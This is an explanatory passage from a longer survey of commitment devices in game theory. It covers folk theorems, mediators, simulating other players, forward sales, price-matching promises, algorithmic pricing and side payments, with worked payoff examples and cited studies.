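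Punishments may also need to be random. Suppose there are two styles of fighting. One player wants to match the other's style, and the other wants to differ. Each can then hold the other to a payoff of 2 only by picking a style at random and keeping it secret. The players therefore draw their fallback actions at random before they commit, and the table doesn't let either device respond to the other's fallback.

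The full theorem almost always requires infinitely many devices, but a finite number can come arbitrarily close to the same result. The theorem also extends to more than two players if the punishing players can coordinate their random choices.

### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma compared

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's security level is 1, which is also its payoff from mutual defection, the base game's only equilibrium. Every outcome the theorem supports is therefore at least as good for both players as that equilibrium. The supported payoffs fill the area with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1), so the players' total welfare ranges from 2 to 4.

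In Chicken, the security level of 2 is lower than what the players get on average in any of the three Nash equilibria. A lottery in which both swerve with probability two thirds and both go straight with probability one third gives each player an expected payoff of 2. The theorem requires only that nobody get less than the security level, so this lottery qualifies. A player who refuses to name it faces an opponent who goes straight, and can then do no better than swerve and get 2. If the probability that both go straight is instead three tenths, each player expects 2.1 and would do strictly worse by refusing.

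Total welfare is 4 with the first lottery, which is less than the 5.33 in the worst Nash equilibrium of the base game and the 4.8 that can result when both drivers decide at random whether to commit to going straight. So conditional commitments can make the outcome worse for the players in Chicken, although they can't in a prisoner's dilemma.

How much this matters depends on how players choose among the many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two would need to talk first, even if nothing they said was binding. Two drivers who could talk would be unlikely to agree on a lottery that makes them crash one time in three, since both would prefer to swerve. But they might still disagree about who should go straight.

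Cooperation that benefits the players may harm others. Kalai and colleagues note that sellers who promise to match any competitor's price can end up charging their customers the monopoly price.

Conditional commitments can also let people share information. In another of the paper's examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and two people must both go there to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they can't communicate, they find it at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose each can choose either a stubborn device, which sends its owner home, or a flexible one, which sends its owner to the other person's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. If each chooses the stubborn device only when the treasure is at their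 own home, they always find it.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

The agreements described so far deter any one player from breaking them, but several players might break one together. A strong equilibrium is one in which no group can change its strategies so that all its members gain. Few games have one. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation.

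Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied how a mediator could help players who are free to delegate their move to it or play directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than playing directly, as with the flexible lawyer.

A version with three players shows how a mediator can keep groups of players from gaining by refusing to delegate together. Suppose everyone gets 1 if all defect, and each player who cooperates loses 1 and gives each of the others 2. If all three cooperate, they get 4 each. The mediator cooperates for all three if all delegate, and otherwise defects for anyone who delegated. If two players refuse to delegate, they can still cooperate with each other, but they get only 2 each. If all three refuse, they can't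 all gain, because their payoffs under the mediator already add up to 12, the highest possible total.

Monderer and Tennenholtz found that mediators can make good outcomes stable against deviations by groups of players in a wide range of games. A mediator's power depends partly on its information. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different information and found a natural class of mediators that can support outcomes that are both fair and efficient, even when players can form coalitions.

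### Protocols that aim to leave only efficient outcomes

Since the folk theorem allows bad equilibria along with good ones, Kalai and colleagues suggested looking for narrower commitment spaces that support only efficient outcomes. Xiong's *Commitment Design* (2018) proposed a procedure that does this for games in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The designer can use it without knowing the players' payoffs.

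The procedure has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the players take turns announcing a complete plan for the game, then take turns accepting or rejecting the whole set. If everyone accepts, the plans become binding, and breaking them brings a penalty worse than any outcome of the game. If anyone rejects them, the plans lapse and the next round begins. If the last round fails, the players play the base game without commitments. Xiong had in mind negotiations like the eighteen rounds that preceded China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

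An extra round at the start can't hurt anyone, because any player can reject the plans and get the outcome of the shorter procedure. If that outcome is inefficient, some set of plans would be better for everyone. Once the others have announced their parts of it, the last player can complete it, and everyone will accept. Xiong reasoned backwards from there to show that the extra round makes every player strictly better off. A game with finitely many outcomes allows only finitely many such improvements, so with enough rounds the result must be efficient.

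That argument assumes that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Without this assumption, Xiong proved only that at least one equilibrium is efficient.

Xiong's result seems to conflict with a negative result from Arieli and colleagues. Their designer also doesn't know the payoffs, and can choose only the order in which decisions come up for commitment. They constructed a four-player game structure in which every order leads to an inefficient outcome for some payoffs. Xiong presents this result as applying to one family of orders, but it applies to every order.

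The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of commitment. In Arieli and colleagues' procedure, each commitment covers a single decision and binds whatever the others do later. In Xiong's, players commit to complete plans, which bind only if everyone accepts.

A game from Arieli and colleagues' paper shows the effect of letting one player's commitment depend on the other's. Row chooses left or right, and then Column chooses between two outcomes. With Row's payoff first, these are (1, 4) and (3, 3) after left, and (0, 0) and (2, 2) after right. Without commitments, Column would choose (1, 4) after left and (2, 2) after right, so Row goes right and both get 2, although both would prefer (3, 3).

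Arieli and colleagues proved that, with two players, the outcome is efficient if the players commit to each decision immediately after all the decisions that could follow it in the game. Column therefore commits first, and does best by committing to (1, 4) if Row goes left and (0, 0) if Row goes right. Row then goes left and gets 1. The outcome is efficient, but Row is worse off than without commitments. Under Xiong's procedure, Row could reject any such plan and get 2, so with enough rounds they reach (3, 3).

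The four-player example is stranger. Player 1 first chooses between two branches of the game:

- On the left, player 3 chooses between 3 for everyone and 1 for everyone.
- On the right, player 2 decides who moves next. Player 4 would choose between (4, 4, −3, 4) and 0 for everyone. Player 3 would choose between −1 for everyone and (2, 5, −2, −2).

Without commitments, the players end up with payoffs of (4, 4, −3, 4), which is bad only for player 3. Suppose player 3 commits first, on the left branch, and player 4 commits next. If player 3 commits to the outcome that gives everyone 3, player 4 still commits to (4, 4, −3, 4), and the players end up there. So player 3 instead commits to the outcome that gives everyone 1.

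Player 1 would now prefer (2, 5, −2, −2) to the left branch, so player 3 can credibly threaten to commit to that outcome. Player 4 prevents this by committing to 0 for everyone. Player 1 then goes left and everyone gets 1, although they could all have had 3. The opportunity to commit has turned an efficient outcome with a total payoff of 9 into an inefficient one with a total of 4.

Under Xiong's procedure, the players would stay at (4, 4, −3, 4), because any other outcome would make at least one of them worse off, and that player would reject it. The veto protects the three players who do well in the base game, but it also leaves player 3 with −3.

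Xiong's main results don't cover the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken when the players choose at the same time. One extension makes every equilibrium efficient in such games, but it penalizes everyone if the last round fails, even if nobody has broken a promise. Players therefore can't decline to commit without incurring the penalty, and can get less than their security level. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Either could break even on average by choosing at random. But whoever must announce a definite plan first will lose, and can't reject the result without incurring the penalty. Another extension avoids that penalty by changing the final vote, but it guarantees only that some equilibrium is efficient.

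### Paying to simulate the other player

Tennenholtz's programs read each other without reducing either player's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can predict the other, and doing so lowers that player's payoff. The simulator learns exactly which action the other player will take and then plays a best response. The other player doesn't know whether they have been simulated.

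In their main example, Alice must decide whether to trust a company's AI system with her savings of $100,000. If she does and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and the company gets $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she walks away in every equilibrium, because the company would be too likely to have the AI defect.

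Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. She can't do so every time in equilibrium, because the company would then always cooperate and she would save the money by trusting it blindly. In one equilibrium, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the company defects 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The equilibrium in which she walks away also remains.

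As the cost of simulation falls, the company defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. She has to simulate just often enough to remove the company's temptation to defect, and that frequency doesn't depend on the cost.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that letting one player simulate the other can help both when the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the simulated player. Their result covers games in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action first. In these games, apart from some with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without it, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly.

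In other games the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. Here Row is the simulator:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column always does better by playing left, so Row plays down and gets 2. But if Column expects Row to simulate, it knows that Row will respond to left with down, which gives Column 1, and to right with up, which gives Column 2. So Column plays right and Row gets 1.

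Row can't do better by deciding not to simulate, because its best response to right still gives it only 1. If simulation has a small cost c, there is a similar equilibrium in which Row simulates half the time and gets 1 − c/2. The original equilibrium also remains, unless someone subsidises simulation so that Row always simulates.

A subsidy has a similar effect in Chicken, because it puts the simulated driver in the same position as a driver who committed first to going straight. The simulator gets 2 plus the subsidy, but it might have got 4 if the other driver had expected it to go straight.

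Both players can lose if one can simulate the other and their cooperation depends on a secret. For example, two people could start a business together and gain 100 each. One of them would then protect their share with a password. If the other could simulate that choice, they would learn the password and steal the money. The first person would expect this and refuse to start the business.

Simulation is also less useful if it can't predict the result of a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions. In the paper's trust game, Alice and Bob each gain 20 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs Alice 2.

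Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than five times in six, because her expected payoff is still positive. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates, and he submits one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Alice's expected gain is then only 0.2, which is less than the simulation cost, so she never simulates, and in the only equilibrium she walks away. This kind of simulation provably can't help in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

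It can help if Alice can choose to trust Bob only partly. Suppose that under partial trust, each gains 10 if the robot cooperates, while she loses 25 and he gains 25 if it defects. Alice then prefers partial trust to full trust unless the robot cooperates at least 88.3% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he usually submits a robot that cooperates just often enough to get it, and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts Bob partly without simulating, and both make a profit.

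This kind of simulation can also help when players need to both coordinate and trust each other, or when cooperation depends on privacy. In the business example, a simulator would learn only that the password was random, so the money would be safe.

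## Firms that commit to forward sales or to pricing rules

An electricity generator may sell part of its output months before producing it, and a shop may promise to match any lower price that a customer finds elsewhere. Both are commitments that affect outsiders, the firms' customers. In simple models, forward sales make firms compete harder, while price-matching promises can let them charge as much as a monopolist would.

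### Selling output in advance

A forward contract is an agreement to deliver goods later at a price set now. Firms usually sign such contracts to protect themselves against price changes. Allaz and Vila (1993), in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*, found that two competing firms would sell forward for another reason, to change how the rival behaves.

In Bizzotto and Hinnosaar's duopoly from earlier, the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. Without forward sales, each firm sells 1/3 and earns 1/9, the Cournot outcome.

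Now suppose that before choosing their outputs, firm 1 sells f units in advance and firm 2 sells g, and each can see what the other has sold. Producing more still lowers the market price, but this no longer affects what firm 1 earns on the f units. If the firms' outputs are x and y, firm 1 therefore chooses x to maximise

(x − f)(1 − x − y)

If firm 1 has sold f units in advance and firm 2 produces y, firm 1's best response is to produce (1 + f − y)/2, so it produces more if it has sold more in advance. If firm 2 has sold g units in advance and both firms best respond, firm 1 produces (1 + 2f − g)/3 and the price is (1 − f − g)/3. Each unit that firm 1 sells in advance raises its own output by two thirds of a unit and lowers firm 2's by one third.

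Buyers who can foresee the market price won't pay more than that in advance, and firm 1 won't accept less. It therefore gets the same price for everything it sells, and its profit is

(1 − f − g)(1 + 2f − g)/9

Firm 1's profit is highest when it sells f = (1 − g)/4 in advance, where g is the amount firm 2 sells in advance. If only firm 1 could sell forward, it would sell 1/4 in advance and reach the Stackelberg outcome, producing 1/2 while firm 2 produced 1/4. When both can, each sells 1/5 in advance and produces 2/5. Compared with no forward sales, the price falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and each firm earns 2/25 instead of 1/9.

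Both firms lose, but neither would do better by refusing to sell forward. The table shows their profits, multiplied by 225 to give whole numbers, if each can sell either nothing or 1/5 in advance.

| | Firm 2 sells nothing in advance | Firm 2 sells 1/5 in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 sells nothing in advance | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| Firm 1 sells 1/5 in advance | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which customers benefit when the firms fail to cooperate. Consumer surplus rises from 0.22 to 0.32. The minimum orders that Bizzotto and Hinnosaar studied can cut consumer surplus to 0.125, even though demand and costs are the same and only the available commitments differ.

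With two rounds of forward trading, the price falls to 1/7. Allaz and Vila proved that as the number of rounds grows, the outcome approaches perfect competition, where the price equals the cost of production.

This result depends on firm 2 seeing firm 1's forward sales. If it can't, it won't respond to them, so firm 1 gains nothing by selling in advance and the Cournot outcome returns. The result also depends on the firms choosing quantities. If they set prices for competing products, a firm that had sold forward would charge less, and its rival would charge less too instead of cutting its output, so neither would want to sell forward. Firms that compete repeatedly may even use forward contracts to collude, because a firm that undercuts the others can win only the sales that aren't already under contract.

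In theory, one round of forward sales lowers the price in this market as much as an increase from two firms to four. Van Koten and Ortmann, in *Structural versus Behavioral Remedies in the Deregulation of Electricity Markets*, compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment where sellers had costs like those of electricity generators. Introducing a forward market increased output and lowered prices. Other laboratory experiments found effects in the same direction, though their size varied. In some, the forward market had a smaller effect than the theory predicted, and adding competitors had a larger one. But in experiments with two rounds of forward trading, output came very close to the prediction.

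### Promises to match a lower price

Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, imagined two firms that each charge either a high or a low price. He took their names, Ethyl and DuPont, from a US antitrust case, but made up the profits:

| | DuPont charges the high price | DuPont charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Ethyl charges the high price | 100, 100 | −10, 140 |
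| Ethyl charges the low price | 140, −10 | 70, 70 |

If Ethyl and DuPont set their prices once, both charge the low price and earn 70. Suppose instead that each has promised its customers to match any lower price from the other. If Ethyl charges the low price while DuPont lists the high one, DuPont's customers also pay the low price, and Ethyl earns 70 instead of 140. Because both firms' customers always pay the same price, neither firm gains by undercutting the other, and both can charge the high price. Raising the price first is also safe, because a firm's customers keep paying the lower price until the other firm raises its own.

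Both firms have to make the promise. If DuPont alone made it, Ethyl couldn't profit by undercutting DuPont, but DuPont could still profit by undercutting Ethyl.

Promises to match price cuts can cost customers a lot. Suppose the two firms in the forward-sales example sell identical goods and compete on price. Without the promises, they undercut each other until the price is close to zero and consumer surplus is close to 0.5. At the monopoly price of 0.50, each firm would earn 0.125. A firm that cut its price to 0.49 would take the whole market and earn almost 0.25, but if its rival matched the cut, it would earn slightly less than 0.125. If both firms promise to match price cuts, the price can therefore stay at 0.50, where consumer surplus is only 0.125.

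Customers accept these promises because each gains from having one. A buyer with a long contract, for example, needn't worry about missing a better offer. The harm comes from everyone having the promise, so a single customer who turned it down would still face high prices. Salop wrote that a court might call this a "free rider effect in reverse".

Some contracts let the seller either match a lower offer or release the customer. This is a weaker commitment, but it still helps the seller because customers must report a rival's secret discount to benefit from it. Salop also pointed out that a promise to match can deter new competitors by making the threat of a price war credible.

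Price matching isn't always harmful, and Salop didn't try to weigh its benefits against the harm. A low-cost shop might use the promise to show customers who don't know local prices that its own are low, since an expensive shop would have to keep giving refunds. The promise may also fail to prevent undercutting, because many customers will go to the cheaper shop if claiming the lower price takes time and paperwork.

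*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) cites laboratory experiments by Deck and Wilson in which sellers who used automated price matching earned more than those who set prices by hand. The result supports Salop's argument where matching is automatic, but it is weaker evidence about shops where customers have to ask for a match.

### Algorithms that respond to rivals' prices

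Automated price matching is one kind of pricing algorithm, a program that sets prices by a formula. According to *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026), algorithms now commonly set the prices of groceries, over-the-counter drugs and rental housing.

Many online retailers set prices with formulas that depend on their rivals' prices. A firm usually rewrites its pricing program less often than the program changes prices, and Brown and MacKay argue that this commits the firm to a rule between rewrites. Like Tennenholtz's programs, this commitment is conditional, but it depends on the rival's current price rather than on the text of the rival's program.

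In the main example, neither firm has costs, and each sells 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. A firm's best response to a rival's price p is (1 + p)/2. If the firms set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Suppose firm 2 gets software that resets its price as soon as firm 1 changes its own. Firm 1 knows that a price cut would win it few customers, because firm 2 would cut its price too. It does best by charging 1.50. Firm 2 responds with 1.25, and firm 1 earns about 1.13 while firm 2 earns about 1.56.

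Prices have risen without any agreement. Firm 2 charges whatever is best for it at each moment, and firm 1 takes that into account. Neither has to trust the other or punish it for cheating.

Firm 1 also has a reason to stay slow. If it could change its price as quickly as firm 2, and neither could commit to a rule, both would go back to charging 1 and earning 1. Firm 1 gains from the difference in speed, though firm 2 gains more.

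If both firms can commit to pricing rules, they can do even better. Suppose each firm's rule is to charge 1 + p/3 when the other firm charges p. Each firm then charges 1.50 and earns a profit of 1.50, as it would in a cartel. If firm 2's price stayed at 1.50, firm 1 could raise its profit to 1.56 by cutting its price to 1.25. But under its rule, firm 2 would respond by charging about 1.42, and firm 1 would earn only 1.46.

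Such rules might look like ordinary competition to a regulator, because each program lowers its price a little when the other does and neither keeps any record of past behaviour. But Brown and MacKay proved that, as in the commitment folk theorem, many outcomes are possible in equilibrium: simple rules of this kind can support almost any pair of prices, not just high ones. They expect high prices because, in their simulations, firms that experimented with different rules tended to end up charging high prices.

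### Evidence from online shops and petrol stations

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They reported, without identifying the shops, that two could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them only early on Sundays. In the three days after one of the weekly shops changed a product's price, the two fastest shops changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual.

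The fastest shop had the lowest prices. For identical products, the daily shop charged about 10% more and the weekly shops 28% and 33% more. This fits the model, in which the faster firm undercuts the slower one, but the slow shops might also have charged more because their customers were more loyal.

To allow for such differences, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the five shops and calculated what would happen if all five set prices at the same time. They estimated that, compared with this case, competition between algorithms raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4.1%. The fastest shop gained most, with 22% more profit. These figures come from a simulation, which assumes that all the shops have the same costs and uses Google searches to estimate their market shares.

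A legal case in Australia provides more direct evidence. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* explains that the competition regulator accused petrol retailers of using a data-sharing platform to propose price rises and monitor how rivals responded. After a settlement in December 2015, Coles, the largest retailer, lost fast access to its rivals' prices, while others kept it.

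Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition weakened and profit margins rose, although the regulator had expected more competition. Coles could no longer respond quickly to its rivals, so it had in effect committed itself to its prices, much like Schelling's bargainer who benefits from being unreachable.

Brown and MacKay cite work by Assad and colleagues on German areas with two petrol stations, where prices rose only if both stations adopted pricing algorithms. This suggests that the increase came from collusion or from commitment by both firms, rather than from one firm changing prices faster than the other.

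### One fast firm with a lasting rule

In the cases so far, the faster firm has only undercut its rival. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, asked what this firm could do if it also kept to the same pricing rule over many periods.

In their example, each firm sells 1 minus 0.75 times its own price plus 0.5 times its rival's. If the firms set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 0.75. A cartel would charge 2 for each product, and each firm would earn 1. The fast firm could instead use a program that charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise charges whatever is most profitable given the rival's price. The rival then earns 0.76 by charging 2.15 and can't earn more at any other price. The fast firm earns 1.21, more than it would in the cartel.

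In Schelling's terms, the fast firm's commitment is a promise rather than a threat. The firm would want to undercut a disobedient rival even without the program. It would also want to undercut an obedient one, because it could earn about 1.44 for a while by charging 1.38 instead of 1.93, but the program prevents this.

The rival maximises its profit in the current period, so it doesn't have to be patient or willing to collude. In simulations where the rival used a learning rule to set its price, the firms quickly reached the same outcome. The example assumes that the program responds instantly and that the firm never abandons the rule. If only one of these assumptions held, neither firm's price would be more than 14% above the competitive level.

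### What the law can restrict

Because these price rises don't require an agreement, they are hard to challenge under laws against price-fixing. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) treat them as a separate kind of harm that needs its own policies.

US lawsuits have instead targeted pricing software that competitors share. The Cato Institute (2026) mentions cases about Rainmaker, which hotels use, and RealPage, which landlords use. The hotel case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, failed in a federal appeals court in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear it (Sethi 2026, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*).

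Banning algorithms that make threats might not be enough to prevent high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a proof by the computer scientist Aaron Roth and four colleagues that programs which seem only to maximise their own seller's profit can produce them too.

In their first paper, Brown and MacKay suggested banning algorithms from using rivals' prices directly but still letting them respond to changes in demand. Regulators could also restrict the collection of rivals' prices, or limit how often firms change their own, as Austria and Australia have done for petrol.

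The Coles settlement shows that a restriction can backfire if it applies to only one firm. Sharing information may also help customers in some markets. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) models firms with limited capacity and finds that sharing occupancy data makes them compete harder, because they then compete for actual rather than average demand.

### Counting the customers

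The table compares the market under each commitment with the same market when firms choose quantities or prices simultaneously and without commitments. Total welfare includes the welfare of the firms and their customers.

| Commitment | Firms' joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of forward sales | 0.22 to 0.16 | 0.22 to 0.32 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Both firms charge 1 + p/3 | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 0.5 | 3.5 to 3.5 |
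| One fast firm with a lasting rule | 1.50 to 1.97 | 2.25 to 0.97 | 3.75 to 2.94 |
| Algorithms at five online shops (estimate) | up 9.6% | down 4.1% | down 0.3% |

When total welfare includes both firms and customers, forward sales raise it and the fast firm's pricing rule lowers it. If it included only the firms, forward sales would lower it and all the pricing rules would raise it.

But even when total welfare includes customers, consumer surplus needs a separate figure, because customers can lose a lot while the total barely changes. When both firms charge 1 + p/3, total welfare stays at 3.5 because every customer still buys one unit from the nearer shop, but customers lose two thirds of their surplus to the firms. At the online shops, too, total welfare barely changes, but Brown and MacKay calculated that customers would lose about $300 million a year if the same effects applied to all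 the personal care products these shops sell online.

In the example with one fast firm, customers lose 1.28 while the firms gain 0.47. The customers could pay both firms to compete and still be better off, but people who shop separately have no practical way to make such an offer.

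## Promises of side payments

One neighbour can often pay another to stop doing harm. Suppose a steel mill earns 3 more by using a process that covers a nearby laundry in smoke, and the smoke costs the laundry 5. If the laundry promises to pay the mill slightly more than 3 if it stops, both gain. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people will reach deals like this whenever property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

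Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked whether this reasoning still works when both players can act and make promises. In their model, the players first announce simultaneously how much each will pay the other after each possible outcome. The promises are public and binding and have no upper limit, but a player can't promise to take money from the other. The players then play the base game and pay whatever they promised for the outcome they reach.

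Jackson and Wilkie confirmed Coase's conclusion for cases like the mill and the laundry, where only one side harms the other. When each player's choice affects the other, promises can fail to produce an efficient outcome, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

### Buying the other player's cooperation

Their main example is a steeper prisoner's dilemma than the one used so far. Two people can each contribute to something they share. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth another 3, but contributing costs 5.

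| | Column contributes | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Row holds back | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

It seems the players could solve the problem by each promising to pay the other 2 for contributing. A player who held back while the other contributed would get 4 but pay 2, which is no better than contributing. If both contributed, the payments would cancel out and each would get 2.

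But if Column makes this promise, Row can do better with a different one. Row promises to pay Column 2 if Row itself contributes, which cancels Column's offer, and 1.1 if Column contributes. Row now does best by holding back. Column contributes, because it gets −1 plus 1.1 by doing so and 0 by holding back. Row ends up with 2.9 and Column with 0.1, so total welfare is 3 instead of 4.

Because either player can cancel the other's offers like this, neither will accept less than it could get if only it could make offers. Jackson and Wilkie call that amount the player's solo payoff. It is the highest payoff the player can reach or come arbitrarily close to, assuming each offer leads to the equilibrium that is worst for the player making it. In this game the solo payoff is 3, since Row can get Column to contribute by promising slightly more than 1.

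They prove that in a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium of the base game survives the introduction of side payments exactly when it gives each player at least that player's solo payoff. Any other outcome must also give each player at least this much, after counting any payments the players make. Because a player might exploit the promises that support such an outcome, it must also give each player at least the solo payoff recalculated with those promises in force.

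In the steeper dilemma, the players would need 3 each, but no outcome gives them more than 4 in total. Every equilibrium is therefore inefficient, and the players randomise over what to offer.

The same theorem can rule out a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Row can promise to pay 2 to Column if Column chooses A and Row chooses B. Column then does best by choosing A whatever Row does, so Row also chooses A and never pays. Each player's solo payoff is 2, and only the better equilibrium remains.

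### Which prisoner's dilemmas promises can solve

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, Row could promise Column slightly more than 1 for cooperating, then defect and keep almost 2 of its payoff of 3. The solo payoff is therefore 2, the same as each player gets from mutual cooperation, so side payments can only just support cooperation in that game.

In any symmetric prisoner's dilemma, a player who buys the other's cooperation and defects gets the temptation payoff minus what the other loses by cooperating against a defector. Working through the theorem's full condition shows that cooperation fails exactly when this is more than the payoff from mutual cooperation, or in other words when

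temptation + lone cooperator's payoff > mutual cooperation + mutual defection

The two sides are equal in the earlier game, since 3 + 0 and 2 + 1 both equal 3. In the steeper game they are 4 − 1 = 3 and 2 + 0 = 2, so cooperation fails.

In terms of total welfare, the condition means that promises fail when one player's cooperation brings more than half of the gain from both cooperating. In the earlier game, total welfare is 2, 3 or 4 when zero, one or two players cooperate, so the first cooperator brings exactly half of the gain. In the steeper game, the totals are 0, 3 and 4, so the first cooperator brings three quarters of the gain, and each player would rather pay the other to cooperate than cooperate itself.

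Two firms that want to restrict their output face a similar obstacle. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production is free. If only one firm could make offers, it would produce 3/5 and pay its rival to produce nothing. It would sell its output for 0.24 and pay the rival 0.04, leaving 0.20. Each firm would therefore need at least 0.20, or 0.40 between them, but even a monopolist earns only 0.25, so the firms fail to restrict output as they want and their customers benefit.

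However, firms that compete on price can use such promises to collude. Suppose each firm promises that, if it undercuts the monopoly price, it will pay its rival half the monopoly profit. Neither firm then gains by undercutting. This would harm their customers as much as mutual promises to match price cuts can.

### How a promise can destroy the best outcome

Side payments can also make things worse when the base game already has an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* gives an example based on Chicken:

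| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Total welfare is highest, at 3, when Row swerves and Column goes straight. This is an equilibrium, but Row prefers the one in which Row goes straight and Column swerves. So Row promises to pay Column 20 if Row swerves and Column goes straight. Row's payoff from that outcome falls from 1 to −19, which is worse than a crash. Row now does best by going straight whatever Column does, so Column swerves.

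Row gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20. Column gets 0 instead of 2, and total welfare falls to 2. The promise works as an unconditional commitment by Row to go straight, even though it looks like a generous offer to Column.

Column can do the same by promising Row 20 if Column swerves and Row goes straight. Each player's solo payoff is 2, but they cannot both get 2, so no equilibrium has both players making definite offers. If both happened to promise 20 at the same time, each would do best by going straight, and they would crash.

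### A third party, or the right to refuse

Promises are harder to cancel when there are more than two players. Suppose Row commits itself against an action by promising to pay every other player 10 if Row takes it. If Row has only one opponent, that opponent could cancel the promise by promising to give the 10 back. With two opponents, one acting alone would have to promise Row 20 but would receive only 10.

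Jackson and Wilkie proved that, with three or more players, side payments can support any outcome in which nobody is worse off than in some Nash equilibrium of the base game. The third player doesn't need a stake in the game, so two players can get the same benefit by leaving deposits with someone they trust. People do this with performance bonds in construction and escrow accounts in property sales.

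However, every Nash equilibrium of the base game survives, including the bad ones. Customers may also suffer, because three identical firms that choose quantities can support the monopoly outcome, while two can't. If all the players except one can act together, they can cancel that player's promises, so the original problem returns.

The number of players has the opposite effect when they negotiate contracts instead of making one-sided promises. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that the equilibria they study are always efficient with two players. With more than two, all of these equilibria are inefficient in some situations if players can stay out of the negotiations.

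Another possible remedy is letting players refuse payments. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, showed that this helps only if a player's consent can depend on what the other has offered. Suppose that in the steeper dilemma, consent cannot depend on the offers. To support mutual contribution, Row must promise a payment for the case where it alone holds back, and Column must accept it. Row can then change that payment to 1.5 and refuse everything Column offers. Column still prefers contributing alone, which gives it 0.5, to holding back too, which gives it 0, so Row holds back and gets 2.5.

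This trick fails if each player instead accepts payments only when the other has made exactly the expected offers. Column would refuse Row's offer of 1.5, neither would contribute, and both would get 0. The players can therefore sustain mutual contribution.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* considers a simpler form of consent, in which the players vote after making their promises and a single objection cancels every promise. This rule, which resembles the veto in Xiong's procedure, lets the players support any division of the maximum total welfare that is a Pareto improvement on some equilibrium of the base game.

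Here is an example:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Row plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without promises, both play A. If Row alone could make promises and Column couldn't object, Row could promise Column a large payment if Row plays A, and slightly more than 1 if both play B. Row would then be sure to play B, and Column would too, because it would get slightly more than −2 from playing B and exactly −2 from playing A. Total welfare would rise from 0 to 7, but Column would lose almost 2.

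With the vote, the players can share the gain. For example, Row promises to pay Column 6 if both play B, which would leave Row with 4 and Column with 3, and both vote to keep the promise. If Row offers anything else, both vote to cancel the promise and then play A. This remedy has a weakness, since promises that anyone can cancel are hardly binding.

### Small promises in several rounds

The paper's main proposal almost matches the results of the vote without letting anyone cancel a promise. Instead, the players make small promises in rounds, much as in Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games. Each round has three steps:

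1. Each player adds promises for any outcomes it likes, up to a small cap for each outcome. It can promise to pay another player or to burn the money, which means that nobody receives it.
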